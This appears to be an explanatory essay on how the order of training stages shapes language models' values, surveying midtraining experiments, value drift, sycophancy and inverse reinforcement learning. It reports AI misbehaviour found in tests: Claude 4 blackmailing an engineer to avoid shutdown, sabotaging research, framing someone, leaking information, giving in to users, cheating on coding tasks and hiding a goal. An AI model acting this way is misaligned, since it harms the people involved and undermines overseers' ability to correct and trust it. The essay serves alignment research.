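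Researchers trained small image classifiers first on pictures with random labels, then on pictures with mostly correct labels. Narrow networks ended up less accurate than networks of the same size that had started with correct labels, while wide networks were almost unaffected. By the end, the narrow networks had largely stopped reproducing the random labels, so the early training had impaired later learning without continuing to control behaviour. In wider networks, the units most active on the early data overlapped less with those most active on the later data, which may be why the early training interfered less with the later training.

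Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights. In the first half of training, the models trained on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, three-quarters of every model's training was on English. At every size, the models that began with something other than English were worse at predicting it. But the models that started with English had trained on about 2.3 times as much of it in total, and even the largest model trained on only about 1.4 billion bytes of text. Harwani and Zheng consider each half long enough for learning to level off, but with so little text, some of the gap may come from less training on English.

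Their remedy, *Exposure Therapy*, replaces 30% of training steps with samples of the data that would otherwise come later. This improved the models' predictions of English and lowered the average loss across both kinds of text. The result supports introducing some of the later material early, though the method again gave the models more practice with English.

These experiments measure how well a model predicts text, so they can't show whether early data make values harder to learn. But they give some reason to doubt that larger models will be less affected by the order of their training. Making the image classifiers wider removed the problem when the amount of data stayed fixed. Harwani and Zheng increased the data along with the size of the language models, as developers usually do, and the problem remained.

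## Experiments that add values between pretraining and post-training

Training a model from scratch for every comparison is expensive, so many researchers start with a finished base model and add values in midtraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, midtraining alone brought most of the benefit. Midtraining also makes it easier to test whether later training overrides earlier values. Nobody knows exactly what a base model has learned about fairness or money from its pretraining text, but in midtraining researchers can teach it one known motive with documents written for the purpose. They can then fine-tune copies of the model on examples that agree with the motive, contradict it, or fit it and a rival motive equally well.

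### A dispatcher with two possible motives

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to ships' crews. They trained one model on documents about clerks who follow a charter. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough for the voyage, has made fewer than three voyages that week and has any specialty the voyage requires. Among the crews that qualify, the one with the fewest voyages that year gets the job, and three further rules settle ties. None of these rules involves cost. They trained another model on documents about clerks who maximize profit by choosing the lowest quote, since the payment for each voyage is fixed. They trained a control model only on unrelated text.

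The documents included memos, logbooks and newspaper articles. Each motive had 47.5 million tokens of documents, and the models trained on them four times, for a total of 190 million tokens. All the models then had the same general instruction training, followed by fine-tuning on 8,192 examples of assigning crews.

In one example, a voyage has a difficulty of 4 and requires a specialist in tides. Only a crew called Kest is skilled enough, and it also gives the lowest quote, 405 coins. The next lowest is 510. The example is ambiguous because a clerk would choose Kest whether they wanted to follow the charter or to make a profit. If Kest charged a starting fee of 400 coins instead of 40, its quote would be 765. The charter would still require Kest, but a clerk who wanted profit would choose the crew at 510. The tests used conflicts like this one, in which the charter's choice cost, on average,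 about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew.

The table gives the results for the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion weights. Each cell gives the percentage of choices that followed the charter, then the percentage that maximized profit. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter | All favour the charter |
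|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 | 98 / 0 |
| Unrelated text (control) | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 | 98 / 0 |
| Profit | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 | 92 / 1 |

When every fine-tuning example was ambiguous, the documents determined how the model behaved. After identical fine-tuning, one model followed the charter 90% of the time and another maximized profit 92% of the time. After Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that contradicted the documents, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model maximized profit only 46% of the time.

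Baines and colleagues describe both results as reversals, but the profit model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's crew. After the same fine-tuning, the control model followed the charter 77% of the time and the profit model only 38%, so the profit documents still had some influence. The charter documents had a much smaller lasting effect, with 13% against the control's 5%. Increasing them to a billion tokens raised the largest model's figure only from 13% to 17%. Two smaller Gemma models showed little resistance to fine-tuning in either direction. Most of these figures come from a single training run, so small differences between them may be chance.

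### How 164 examples could be enough

Baines and colleagues give three figures for the amount of conflicting text: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. The 164 examples were each 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so they must total at least 49,200 tokens, which rules out the lowest figure. The middle figure implies a plausible average of about 490 tokens per example. The highest would fit if it counts both of the model's passes through the data. If the middle figure is right, the model had been trained on about 600 times as much text about the charter, even without counting repeats. The model learned only from the answers in the examples, which made up about 2% of the conflicting text, or roughly 1,600 tokens by the middle figure.

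The contrast is less strange if we compare the evidence for each motive instead of the number of tokens. The ambiguous examples fit both motives, so they don't favour either. Maximizing profit explains all 8,192 answers, including the 164 conflicting examples, while following the charter explains only 8,028. The fine-tuning data as a whole therefore favour profit, even though 98% of the examples are compatible with the charter.

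An ideal reasoner would need very few such examples. Suppose it starts with odds of 13 to 1 in favour of the charter over profit, roughly the ratio of 90% to 7%. If a clerk who wants profit picks the cheapest crew 95% of the time, and a clerk who follows the charter picks it by mistake 5% of the time, each conflicting example shifts the odds towards profit by a factor of 19, so one example would make profit the more likely explanation. In CoinRun, a few levels that separated the two aims also made a large difference.

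So a small amount of late training can override a much larger amount of earlier training if it directly shows what to do in the disputed situation and the rest of the late training is neutral. For the robot arm, a few demonstrations near hands, whether careful or careless, could outweigh many written descriptions of how arms behave.

The conflicting examples also made the charter model sensitive to price. After purely ambiguous fine-tuning, its rate of choosing the charter's crew stayed about the same as that crew became more expensive, but after fine-tuning with 2% conflicting examples, the rate dropped sharply as the price rose.

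### Models that still profess the charter

Baines and colleagues also questioned the two charter models, one of which followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%. The models did about equally well on questions covering its rules, and both recited the rules when asked how they would pick a crew. They were also about equally likely to choose rules over profit in everyday questions, such as whether to give an order to a cheaper supplier when a fairness policy says another is next in line.

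One of these models had largely abandoned the charter, but an engineer who only talked to them would have had no reason to suspect it. The fine-tuning examples were all crew assignments, so they changed how the model did that task without changing its general statements. The model had not forgotten the rules it was breaking, since it could still describe them.

Reinforcement learning (RL) led to a similar split. Baines and colleagues added the weight changes from midtraining to a released Gemma model that could already reason in writing, then fine-tuned it on ambiguous assignments. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it followed the charter 40% of the time, compared with 20% for a control, though they report this gap as 34 points elsewhere in the paper. With RL and no written reasoning, the gap was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew.

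Both motives earn the full reward on ambiguous assignments, so the reward alone doesn't explain the shift towards profit. Adding up prices may earn the reward more reliably because it's easier to get right than applying seven rules in order. When the model could reason before answering, it often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest one anyway. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

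### Rules that the examples left out

Alignment midtraining is supposed to help most in situations that post-training doesn't cover. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that all followed the charter but depended on only five of its seven rules, though the documents had described all seven. The other two rules were the limit on weekly voyages and a tie-breaker based on how often a crew had recently been deferred.

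Every model, including the control, learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly. On the two rules left out of the examples, the documents raised GLM's success rate from 19% to 53% and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The documents therefore helped in situations the examples didn't cover, but far less reliably than examples did.

Even this may overstate how much a description can teach, because about half of the documents worked through a specific case, and the models probably learned much of what they did from those demonstrations. When Baines and colleagues replaced the worked cases for the two missing rules with general descriptions, the improvement shrank. In a separate test with ambiguous fine-tuning, a smaller Gemma model followed the charter 65% of the time after reading the usual documents and 37% after reading documents without any worked cases, compared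 with 22% for the control.

Another experiment found that leaving a rule out of later training can weaken it. The researchers wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language with eight unusual rules, such as writing AND in capitals. They then fine-tuned models on correct programs that needed only four of the rules. After 1,024 examples, the largest model followed the other four rules in 50% of tests, down from 75% before fine-tuning. The smallest model's rate fell from 48% to 9%. The models followed these rules less often even though none of the programs broke them.

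### When documents explain the later examples

Chloe Li and colleagues reported a more favourable result in 2026 with *Model Spec Midtraining*, a method that trains a base model on documents explaining the values behind a behaviour before training it on examples of that behaviour. In one experiment, the behaviour was a preference for cream cheese. One model's documents explained the preference by affordability, and another's by a liking for America. If the explanation matters, training both models on the same cheese examples should make the first place more weight on affordability in general and make the second more pro-American.

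Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models. They measured whether documents and examples achieved more together than their separate effects would predict:

interaction = both − examples only − documents only + neither.

Suppose a model makes pro-American choices 20% of the time with neither kind of training, 30% after training on documents only, and 25% after training on examples only. If the two effects simply add, the model should reach 35% after training on both. If it reaches 50%, the interaction is 15 points, which suggests that the documents changed what the model learned from the examples.

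Seven of the 12 interactions were positive, one only marginally, and the other five were indistinguishable from zero. In three of the models, documents about America had a stronger effect without the cheese examples than with them. The documents often changed behaviour by themselves, but less often changed what the model learned from the later examples.

The method did better in a safety experiment. Li and colleagues had tested whether models acting as office assistants would do harmful things, such as leaking information, when their goals or autonomy were threatened. When Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment, a Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on good examples behaved harmfully in 44% of tests, compared with 6% for one also trained on the documents. Reversing 2% of the examples raised these rates to 65% and 31%. With 20% reversed, the model trained on the documents behaved harmfully in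 67% of tests, the same rate as before any of this training. A Qwen3 model returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the examples were reversed.

These documents gave more protection than those about the charter. One likely reason is that the remaining examples supported the documents, whereas the remaining examples in the crew task were neutral. The test also differed more from the fine-tuning examples, which were questions and answers, so the reversed examples were a less precise guide to what to do in it.

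Researchers at Google DeepMind tried the approach on a much more capable model, Gemini 3 Flash. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that fine-tuning on conversations improved behaviour in all of their alignment tests, including one in which a simulated patient tries to get the model to endorse delusions. Adding documents about the same traits improved results further in most of the tests. But the researchers took many weeks to get any benefit from the documents, and here, too, early models could list the traits without reliably showing them in conversation.

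Midtraining can also limit how far a model generalises from bad examples. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, trained a base model on documents saying that AI systems behave unsafely only in a special mode, marked by an invented token. They then fine-tuned it on dangerous advice with the token present. Without the token, the model gave bad advice in 21% of tests, compared with 49% for a model that had seen the same token but not the documents. On tests less similar to the training, the rates of misaligned behaviour were 17% and 41%.

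The early documents therefore affected what the model learned from later data, much as Li and colleagues hoped. However, the result didn't replicate reliably in a smaller and a larger model, and prompts that resembled the fine-tuning prompts brought back some of the bad behaviour. A simpler method, explicitly instructing the model to give harmful advice during fine-tuning, worked at least as well.

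Later rewards can still change a trained character. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that models trained to follow a set of rules still learned to break them when RL rewarded doing so, although some of the trained traits survived.

### A reasoning model and more realistic tests

In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI tested the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one version on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AI systems and another on a similar amount about badly behaved ones. A third version was trained on neither set. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't strengthen or hide the effects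 of the documents.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the version given good documents did best and the version given bad documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. All three versions scored much higher than the original models.

In conversation, the versions no longer ranked in the same order. The researchers ran seven tests on matters such as deception, blackmail and compliance with the company's rules. In five of them, the version trained on good documents and the version trained on bad ones scored about the same. The version trained on good documents did better on blackmail, but the one trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both scored at least as well as the version trained on neither.

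If the models had imitated the AI systems they read about, the bad documents should have made them worse. The researchers suggest that both sets of documents made alignment failures more salient to the models, which may have helped them learn good behaviour during RL. If so, the topic of the documents mattered more than the conduct they described.

In tests where the model acted as an agent, including coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the three versions had similar average scores. The RL stage affected behaviour more than the documents did, both in these tests and in conversation. Alignment improved during RL in all but one of the conversation tests, although the training contained nothing specifically about safety. The later stage therefore mostly outweighed the earlier one in this experiment, but it didn't replace good values with bad ones.

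The researchers call these results preliminary. They tried only one kind of document, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. The documents were stories and reports about an AI's choices, which are very different from practice at using tools.

### Which later training wears compassion away

Later training can also weaken a value without contradicting it. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama model with 8 billion weights, already trained on about 3,000 synthetic documents on compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, such as answering questions, summarizing and brainstorming, and another on 5,000 coding examples. Another AI model then graded each copy's answers to 30 questions on how well they considered animals' interests.

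| Later training | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| SFT on helpfulness | 35.7% |
| SFT on coding | 65.2% |
| RL on helpfulness | 15.4% |
| RL on coding | 30.3% |

SFT on helpfulness greatly reduced the score, while SFT on coding made no statistically significant difference. When a farmer asked about several hundred wild horses on his land, the helpfulness model explained how to cull them and what it would cost. The coding model also put culling first, but mentioned the ethical problems and suggested fertility control and adoption.

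The pattern also appeared in other languages, although all the fine-tuning was in English. On non-English questions, the model scored 38.6% before fine-tuning, 22.9% after helpfulness training and 48.6% after coding training.

Seawell and colleagues think that general advice and moral judgement use overlapping parts of the network, so training on one disturbs the other, while code uses mostly separate parts. They didn't examine the network to check this. A simpler explanation is that the helpfulness data taught the model to give brief, practical answers, which leave less room for unprompted points about animals. If so, this training might have suppressed the compassion rather than removed it.

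Some of the decline was probably a general loss of quality. The test's control questions check that a model doesn't extend moral concern to things that cannot feel. The score on these fell from 56% to 22% after helpfulness training, and rose to 78% after coding training. It is also unclear whether unrelated training is usually harmless or code is a special case, because the experiment didn't include a third kind of data, such as mathematics.

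Coding had been harmless without RL, but RL on only 1,500 coding prompts halved the compassion score. The two RL runs used different reward models, so the difference in their results may not come from the prompts. But both reward models had learned from human preferences, which rarely concern animals. A reward based on what people like can therefore weaken an earlier value even if no one judged against it.

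*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), an earlier study of the same approach, found that ordinary fine-tuning could erase the advantage of documents over direct examples. A model trained on documents scored 77% for compassion, and one trained on compassionate answers to questions scored 40%. After fine-tuning on 2,500 unrelated instruction examples, they scored 48% and 42%. After 5,000, both scored about 52%. The model trained on documents had learned from about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the initial gap doesn't prove that documents are the better format.

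Brazilek and Tidmarsh note that the effects in *Alignment Pretraining* lasted much better through SFT than their own did. They suggest the order of training may explain the difference, since they added their documents to a model that was already an assistant rather than to a base model.

### From added documents to pretraining itself

Documents added in midtraining are an imperfect substitute for what a model learns in pretraining. The 190 million tokens about the charter make up about 0.2% of the text in Olmo 3's midtraining alone, and they all concern one invented task. Ordinary pretraining text shows people acting on their motives in a great many situations, but it rarely states those motives as explicitly as the charter documents do. The model also learns from it while still learning the language. A motive learned that way might be more deeply connected to the model's other abilities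 and harder to override. Minder and colleagues found an advantage in starting from the first token, which gives this idea some support.

The control model in the crew experiment offers limited evidence about a preference from ordinary pretraining. It had not been trained on text about either kind of clerk, yet after ambiguous fine-tuning it favoured profit, by 55% to 37%. When 2% of the examples favoured the charter, it followed the charter 77% of the time. So this preference was also easy to override, but it was weak to begin with, and Baines and colleagues had designed their fictional world to avoid associations from pretraining.

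A stronger test would compare a preference that base models already hold firmly with an equally firm one added in midtraining. Researchers could count how many direct counterexamples it takes to reverse each. If the preference from pretraining took many more, they could infer little about the habits that models learn first from the fact that only 164 examples overturned the charter.

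## Values traced through the training of released models

Baines and colleagues wrote the documents that taught each of their models its first motive, so they knew what that motive was. But most models acquire their values from data that nobody chose for that purpose. To find out when a model acquires its values, researchers ask successive checkpoints from its training the same questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually changes a model's values a great deal, while the effect of later stages depends on the data and the training method.

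### Opinions before and after each stage

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families through post-training. They asked each checkpoint 550 questions, five times each, on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. These probabilities, averaged over a topic's 50 questions, represent the model's value on that topic. *Drift magnitude* is the change in one of these averages over a training stage. *Drift time* is the share of the stage's training steps completed before the average nears its highest or lowest point.

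SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised one Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. SFT on Alpaca's general instructions raised the same model's probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01, but raised its probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach opinions. WildChat's replies came from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides, so the Llama model probably picked up its neutrality from that earlier chatbot rather than from preferences people had expressed.

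The researchers then applied preference optimization with three algorithms: PPO, a common RL algorithm for RLHF; DPO; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use the starting model as a reference. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer changed after training on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
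| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes from preference optimization as minimal. That is fair for abortion, but SimPO shifted stances on climate change by more than the 0.15 that SFT on Alpaca added to support for immigration.

The researchers attribute the generally small changes to the data, because the preferred and rejected replies in standard comparisons often differ in style or tone but take the same side. To test this, they had another model write two replies to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. With the supportive replies marked as preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, but PPO left it unchanged. PPO includes a KL penalty, and weakening it allowed larger changes, as the formula for the best policy predicts. With the opposing replies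 marked as preferred, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, since the model had rarely opposed immigration after SFT. Preference optimization can therefore change values that SFT has set, but only if the preferred and rejected replies differ on those values and the algorithm allows a large enough change.

### Coming first is not enough

SFT was the first stage in all of these runs, so its influence could have come from the method or from its place in the order. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, separated the two. They took survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States answer differently, and used SFT to make 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The share of training answers that matched the Democratic majority ranged from 0% to 100%. They scored each version by

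agreement = D / (D + R),

where D and R count the answers that match the Democratic and Republican majorities. The scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The researchers then trained every version again on new mixtures of answers.

A second round of SFT overrode the preference each version had learned first. Every version's score crossed 0.5 when between 40% and 60% of the new answers were Democratic. With DPO, an evenly balanced mixture left each version's score close to where it had started, and the most one-sided versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach 0.5. Some versions never reached 0.5 when their training included GRPO, an RL algorithm that compares several of the model's own answers to the same question. This is probably partly because GRPO has no differing answers to compare when a model always gives the same one.

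The first preference had no lasting advantage when later training gave the models new answers to imitate, but it lasted longer when later training worked by comparing answers. On questions the training data didn't cover, the models' preferences moved in the same direction but not as far.

Models also kept a trace of an old preference after training reversed it. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on answers from the party each model currently agreed with less, then measured how many of its answers switched. The table covers models with three stages of training.

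| Preference after the last stage | First preference was the same | First preference was neutral | First preference was the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 28% | 41% | 83% |
| Republican | 25% | 44% | 62% |

Models returned to an abandoned preference more readily than others adopted it for the first time. The neutral column covers models that currently lean the same way but never clearly leaned the other way, a comparison that many studies of forgetting lack. The groups aren't perfectly matched, because each covers a range of scores. In models with only two stages, the first preference had received one round of training instead of two, and the opposite and neutral groups differed by 8 percentage points in one direction and hardly at all in the other. This fits the finding that longer early training has a stronger lasting effect.

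### 265 values in one model

Political opinions are a small part of what a model values. Researchers have traced a much wider range through Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. They used 43,960 questions, each of which implicitly sets two of 265 values against each other. A language model judged which value each answer favoured, and the researchers turned the results into scores with a formula similar to those that rank chess players:

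P(value i beats value j) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_j − s_i)),

where s is a value's score. A value that leads another by one point wins about 73% of the time.

Olmo's ranking of values changed most during SFT on instructions and during DPO. It changed less during an earlier round of SFT on reasoning, and least during the final RL, which rewarded only answers that a program could check. SFT made safety-related values more prominent, and DPO then reversed much of this. Olmo is therefore a counterexample to the idea that preference optimization does not change a model's values.

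Many of the 265 scores moved together because they depend on refusals. A model can show respect for intellectual property, for example, by refusing to copy a text. A single change in how readily it refuses can therefore look like a change in dozens of values. The researchers wrote new questions that didn't call for refusals, and safety-related values still tended to move together, though less strongly.

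They also trained the SFT version on 16,000 of Olmo's DPO comparisons, once as released and once with the preferred and rejected replies swapped. The swapped data changed the model's values more than the original data did, and pushed them further towards safety, the direction SFT had already set. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiment, DPO had likewise reinforced existing opinions more easily than it reversed them.

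A reply can be better than the alternative without being good enough for a model to learn from. When the researchers trained the model on data in which the preferred reply was the less harmful of two, it became less safe. The preferred replies were still much more harmful than what the model would have written itself.

### When models give in to users

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to change its answer to suit the user without any new evidence. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced it through 741 checkpoints of 30 open models. They presented short moral accounts, including one about someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers wrote the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", so that every checkpoint had the same answer to defend. The user then disagreed or made a neutral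 remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The measure of giving in is

probability of switching after disagreement − probability of switching after the neutral remark.

In most of these models, sycophancy appeared before post-training, although developers often blame it on post-training that rewards agreement. OLMo 3 7B's sycophancy score rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, which introduced instruction data. K2-Horizon was already sycophantic at the earliest checkpoint measured, while Apertus showed little sycophancy until supervised fine-tuning raised its score from 0.10 to 0.27. The median change in score between base and released models was 0.11, with increases in some models and decreases in others.

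These averages conceal which questions a model gives in on. Huang and Cai tested how well each checkpoint's pattern across questions predicted the released model's pattern:

share of error removed = 1 − (error using the checkpoint's pattern) / (error without it).

Both predictions also accounted for how often the checkpoint switched without pressure. Base models removed a median of only 3% of the error. In six models the researchers examined closely, the checkpoint after the model's own DPO removed 85% to 98%. Models with the same base but different post-training removed at most 44%. On the peanut account, for example, disagreement raised the probability of switching from 0.12 to 0.94 in Hermes 3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 in Meta's own assistant built on the same base.

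A model can therefore have a general tendency to give in before post-training, which then determines where that tendency appears. Bhatia and colleagues averaged over 50 questions per topic, so they could have missed such changes. The exceptions were five models trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT. Their base model removed 33% to 94% of the error across the five, which fits the evidence that RL tends to preserve more of a model's existing behaviour.

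Tracing checkpoints shows when a behaviour changed but not what caused the change. Huang and Cai point out that the data, training method, length of training and model size all vary together. The new instruction data are the most likely cause of OLMo's jump in midtraining, but confirming this would require repeating that stage without them. A change during SFT is also weak evidence that SFT created the behaviour, because SFT may have brought out something that pretraining prepared. A stage with no visible effect may still affect behaviour later, as pretraining did for the matched models of Lu and colleagues.

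### Why Claude 4 blackmailed engineers in tests

Anthropic had to explain a behaviour that it had not intended to teach. In fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

- Anthropic's training for good behaviour had accidentally rewarded such actions.
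- Training for other abilities had generalised badly.
- Safety training had left a gap, and the model had fallen back on what it learned in pretraining.

They concluded that the gap in safety training was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, whereas in the tests the model acted on its own, reading and sending email. They think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story would. Its safety training hadn't covered this kind of situation, just as the robot arm's training hadn't covered the new kitchen.

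In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research. It misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, though the rate was still quite high with its own name. The effect of its safety training seems to depend partly on the model acting as the character called Claude.

The researchers also tried changing what the base model expected of AIs. They trained it on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. The stories weren't about blackmail, but after the same ordinary SFT, models trained on them misbehaved significantly less than models that hadn't seen them. A larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

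In separate experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 was fine-tuned on examples of good behaviour. The table gives average rates of misbehaviour across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them and explaining why | About 30 million | About 3% |
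| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The assistant did the right thing in every example of temptation, but training on this behaviour alone had little effect. To get the explanations, Kutasov and colleagues told Claude to consider matters such as honesty and human oversight when it wrote the examples, then removed those instructions before training. The advice examples were the least similar to the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, but the model trained on them did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Its success depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution; without it, the rate was 19%.

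These results are good evidence that safety training had left a gap, but weaker evidence that pretraining filled it, because good examples and stories could reduce blackmail whatever its source. Kutasov and colleagues reject the other two explanations partly because alignment improved during RL, even in a model without the special documents. But that RL used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the improvement doesn't rule out that training on coding or other tasks contributed to the blackmail.

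A comment on the forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* makes a similar objection and suggests that Claude resorted to blackmail to be helpful. This reading fits a sample of Claude's reasoning, in which Claude had been given the goal of serving American interests and argued that being shut down would prevent it from doing so. An AI in a thriller might reason the same way, so the sample can't settle the question. It would be more informative to run the blackmail test on checkpoints before and after each training stage, especially if a copy that skipped the training on other abilities were tested too.

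### The Assistant as a character

The idea that Claude fell back on a story draws on the persona selection model, in which post-training selects and refines one of the many characters a base model can simulate. According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over possible Assistants. Each post-training example is then evidence that makes the characters who would have given that reply more probable.

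Suppose a model assigns a 25% probability to an Assistant who would blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, and 75% to a principled one. Both would refuse to help a user build a bomb, so any number of such refusals leaves the odds at 3 to 1 in favor of the principled one. But suppose a reply explaining why coercion is wrong is twice as likely to come from the principled Assistant. Five such replies, treated as independent evidence, multiply the odds by 32, to 96 to 1, and the blackmailer's probability falls to about 1%. The bomb refusals correspond to the ambiguous crew assignments in Baines and colleagues' experiment.

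Some odd behaviour is easier to explain if it draws on what the model learned in pretraining. A model trained to use outdated names for birds began answering other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and said the United States had 38 states. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to name the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged that goal.

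Another reported result is harder to explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem and a request to help poison a city's water. The model completed the message with the coin landing on the side for the harmless task 88% of the time, and on the other side 1% of the time. In similar tests, its base model mostly treated the two sides as equally likely. The message was in the user's voice, so post-training had affected more than the Assistant's own lines. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced other text the network writes, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

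Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an AI's behaviour its character explains. A network could learn to switch between characters to keep users engaged, even if none of the characters had that aim. The Assistant character may also vary between contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found that even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think.

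In the online discussion of the essay by Marks and colleagues, one reader objected that the theory explains results after the fact. Training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, supposedly because malicious characters write such code. The reader argued that careless programmers write far more of it, so the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. A co-author replied that the training examples contained flaws inserted for no apparent reason, which made carelessness a poor explanation, and that the result with bird names would be hard to explain the other way. The objection still has some force, because a prediction made in advance would be more convincing.

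Another commenter offered a rival account, taken from the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. In it, developers train a helpful, harmless and honest character, but long RL on difficult tasks then distorts it. The model comes to interpret "honest" more loosely, and steps that were once only useful, such as acquiring resources, become aims in themselves. On this account, the values that override human teaching come from later training, so adding better stories to pretraining would not be enough. Blackmail should also become more common as RL on tasks continues, whereas if a gap in safety training were the cause, it would be present from the start.

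### Whether the effect survives reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effects of earlier training on a smaller Claude model lasted through reinforcement learning. They gave one version ordinary supervised fine-tuning and trained three others on documents about the constitution as well. Two of those three also had additional high-quality examples. After all four versions went through reinforcement learning, the three trained on the documents kept their advantage in tests of the constitution and in a broader alignment assessment.

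In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, by contrast, good and bad documents led to similar average behaviour after RL. Anthropic's documents described the character and reasoning of one named assistant, while OpenAI's described the choices of AI systems in general. The amount of text alone probably doesn't explain the different results. OpenAI used far more than the 14 million tokens with which Anthropic had seen an effect, although Anthropic's strongest results came from larger collections.

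The later training probably matters more. Anthropic's RL rewarded harmless behaviour, so it reinforced what the documents had taught and was not a strict test of whether those lessons would persist. OpenAI's RL on reasoning tasks came closer to such a test. The difference between the documents' effects faded during that training, but good behaviour itself did not.

Neither experiment tested what happens when RL rewards the opposite of what the documents teach. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encourage cheating. A direct comparison would use two copies of a model trained on the constitution and two copies of the same model without that training. One copy from each pair would then get RL on harmlessness, and the other would get RL on coding tasks it could pass by cheating.

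## Whether watching people teaches a value or only its outward signs

Anthropic could train Claude on a written account of the values it had in mind, but the people who guide the robot arm leave only a record of movements, and the same movements can serve different aims. The arm may therefore learn the wrong aim even if no earlier habit interferes. Its preference would then fail the coverage test, however strong the first stage of training was, because the demonstrations were not enough to show what people cared about.

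### Two rewards that fit the same demonstrations

Ordinary RL looks for the behaviour that best earns a given reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would make it the best choice. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A key difficulty they identified, which they called degeneracy, is that a large set of rewards can fit the same behaviour.

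Suppose the arm loses 1 point for the time a fast pass takes and 2 points for the time a slow pass takes. A "hand reward" subtracts 5 more points for passing fast near a hand. A "spill reward" subtracts 5 more for passing fast with a full cup. During the demonstrations, people happened to reach towards the arm only when it was carrying a full cup.

| Scene | Demonstrated? | Slow pass, either reward | Fast pass, hand reward | Fast pass, spill reward |
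|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cup, hand nearby | Yes, slowly | −2 | −6 | −6 |
| Empty cup, no hand | Yes, fast | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Empty cup, hand nearby | No | −2 | −6 | −1 |
| Full cup, no hand | No | −2 | −1 | −6 |

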